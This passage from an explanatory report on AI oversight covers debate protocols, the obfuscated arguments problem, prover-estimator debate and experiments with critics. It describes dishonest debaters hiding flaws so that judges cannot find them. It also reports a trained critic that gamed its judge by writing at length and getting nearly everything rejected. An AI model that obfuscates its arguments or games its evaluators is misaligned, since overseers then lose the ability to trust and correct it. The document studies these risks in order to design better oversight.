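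The recommendation on tutoring depends on seven pairs about test scores. Suppose it would fail only if at least four of them were wrong. Three random checks would then find an error at least 97 percent of the time when the recommendation fails. The price per pupil has no such margin, since a single error could make it wrong. An author who wants the report to be easy to verify should therefore use several independent sources for each important conclusion and flag any conclusion that depends on just one.

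### Debate

Another way to find a single error is to have an opponent look for it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The opponent can choose the step the judge examines. For example, it might dispute the claim that tutoring raises test scores, then one of the seven trials behind it, then one number in that trial's results table, so that the judge has to check only that number.

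If the opponent knows where the error is, one check is enough, but even an unreliable opponent can help. The checkers' plan needs only 55 random checks to meet their limit, so five of their 60 can go to pairs that a critic model selects. If those five include a single hidden error 60 percent of the time, the checkers' chance of finding it rises from 15 percent to 0.6 + 0.4 × 55/400, or about 66 percent. The loss needed to deter the error then falls from 5.7 times the gain to about half the gain.

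The 60 percent figure is invented. An author who could test drafts against the same critic would look for errors that the critic misses. The 55 random checks protect the checkers against a poor critic. The checkers should calculate the upper bound from those 55 alone, because the critic's choices are not a random sample.

### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

Debate fails if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and found they could apparently construct such arguments for every physics question they studied.

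They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but whose factors are unknown. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one is false could factor the number, so the opponent can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long honest argument, and a judge who checks a few steps of either argument will probably find them all correct.

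Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. The checkers face the same limit when only one pair is wrong.

Obfuscation is probably less of a problem for citations than for long chains of reasoning. A model that can open the sources can read all 400 pairs, and any misquoted price will be in one of them. Obfuscation is more likely when every source is accurate but a forecast combines dozens of uncertain assumptions.

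### Two replies

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by requiring the defending model to write out the complete argument. The opponent then points to a faulty step, which the judge checks. Under their assumptions, the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

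The method works only if the models can predict human judgements well and can write out reasoning that people could verify in full, given enough time. The complete argument may be very long, but the tutoring report already lists its claims and sources, so this form of debate suits the checkers' task fairly well. But the opponent has to see those sources. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that adding an opponent makes short checks possible but doesn't, in general, let an author prove a claim while keeping the evidence secret.

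Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the step-by-step search but remove the need to find the flaw:

1. One model, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The other model, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
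4. The debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

If neither model can locate the flaw, the estimator can lower all its probabilities slightly, and the prover can't reliably show that any one of them is wrong, so the flawed argument fails. An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.

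However, some correct arguments fail too. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 smaller claims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only 37 percent, and the prover gains little by disputing any one probability. Honest provers are therefore certain to win only if they can find a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities barely affect the conclusion. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 version corrects this.

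Li and colleagues replace the estimates with random selection. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and its author loses, or picks a smaller claim at random to continue from. Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. In the case where two thirds of the papers support a claim, each round has at least a one in four chance of moving to a false claim. The chance of this happening in all three rounds of a debate is at least one in 64, so about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would expose a false conclusion 95 percent of the time. With 99 smaller claims at every step, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements.

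They also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. So even with an opponent, checkers need either arguments that tolerate some errors or some understanding of how the answers relate to one another.

All these results assume that at least one side is honest and capable enough. Chen and colleagues doubt that this assumption is always realistic. For example, if a vendor runs the same model on both sides, the critic may miss the same errors as the author.

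### Experiments with debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds of debate brought no measurable improvement over the first critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but checkers could reasonably begin with a single critique, which also takes less computation.

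Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the training setup in which the judge's scores had risen while accuracy fell. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the correct answers determined the reward. More importantly, it stayed near its peak as training continued. In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and got the judge to reject almost everything. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words prevented this, but the critiques lost some detail and nuance.

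*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 human judgements on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single AI adviser brought no improvement. Among AI models acting as judges, results ranged from a clear gain for GPT-5.2 to an apparent loss for Claude Sonnet 4.

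None of these experiments tested whether a critic can find unsupported citations in a long report. Even after reading a debate, the human judges were wrong more than 40 percent of the time, so the head teachers shouldn't accept or dismiss an objection just because one side argues better. For each of the five pairs it selects, the critic should quote the passage that appears to contradict the claim and give its location. A checker should then open the source and read around that passage.
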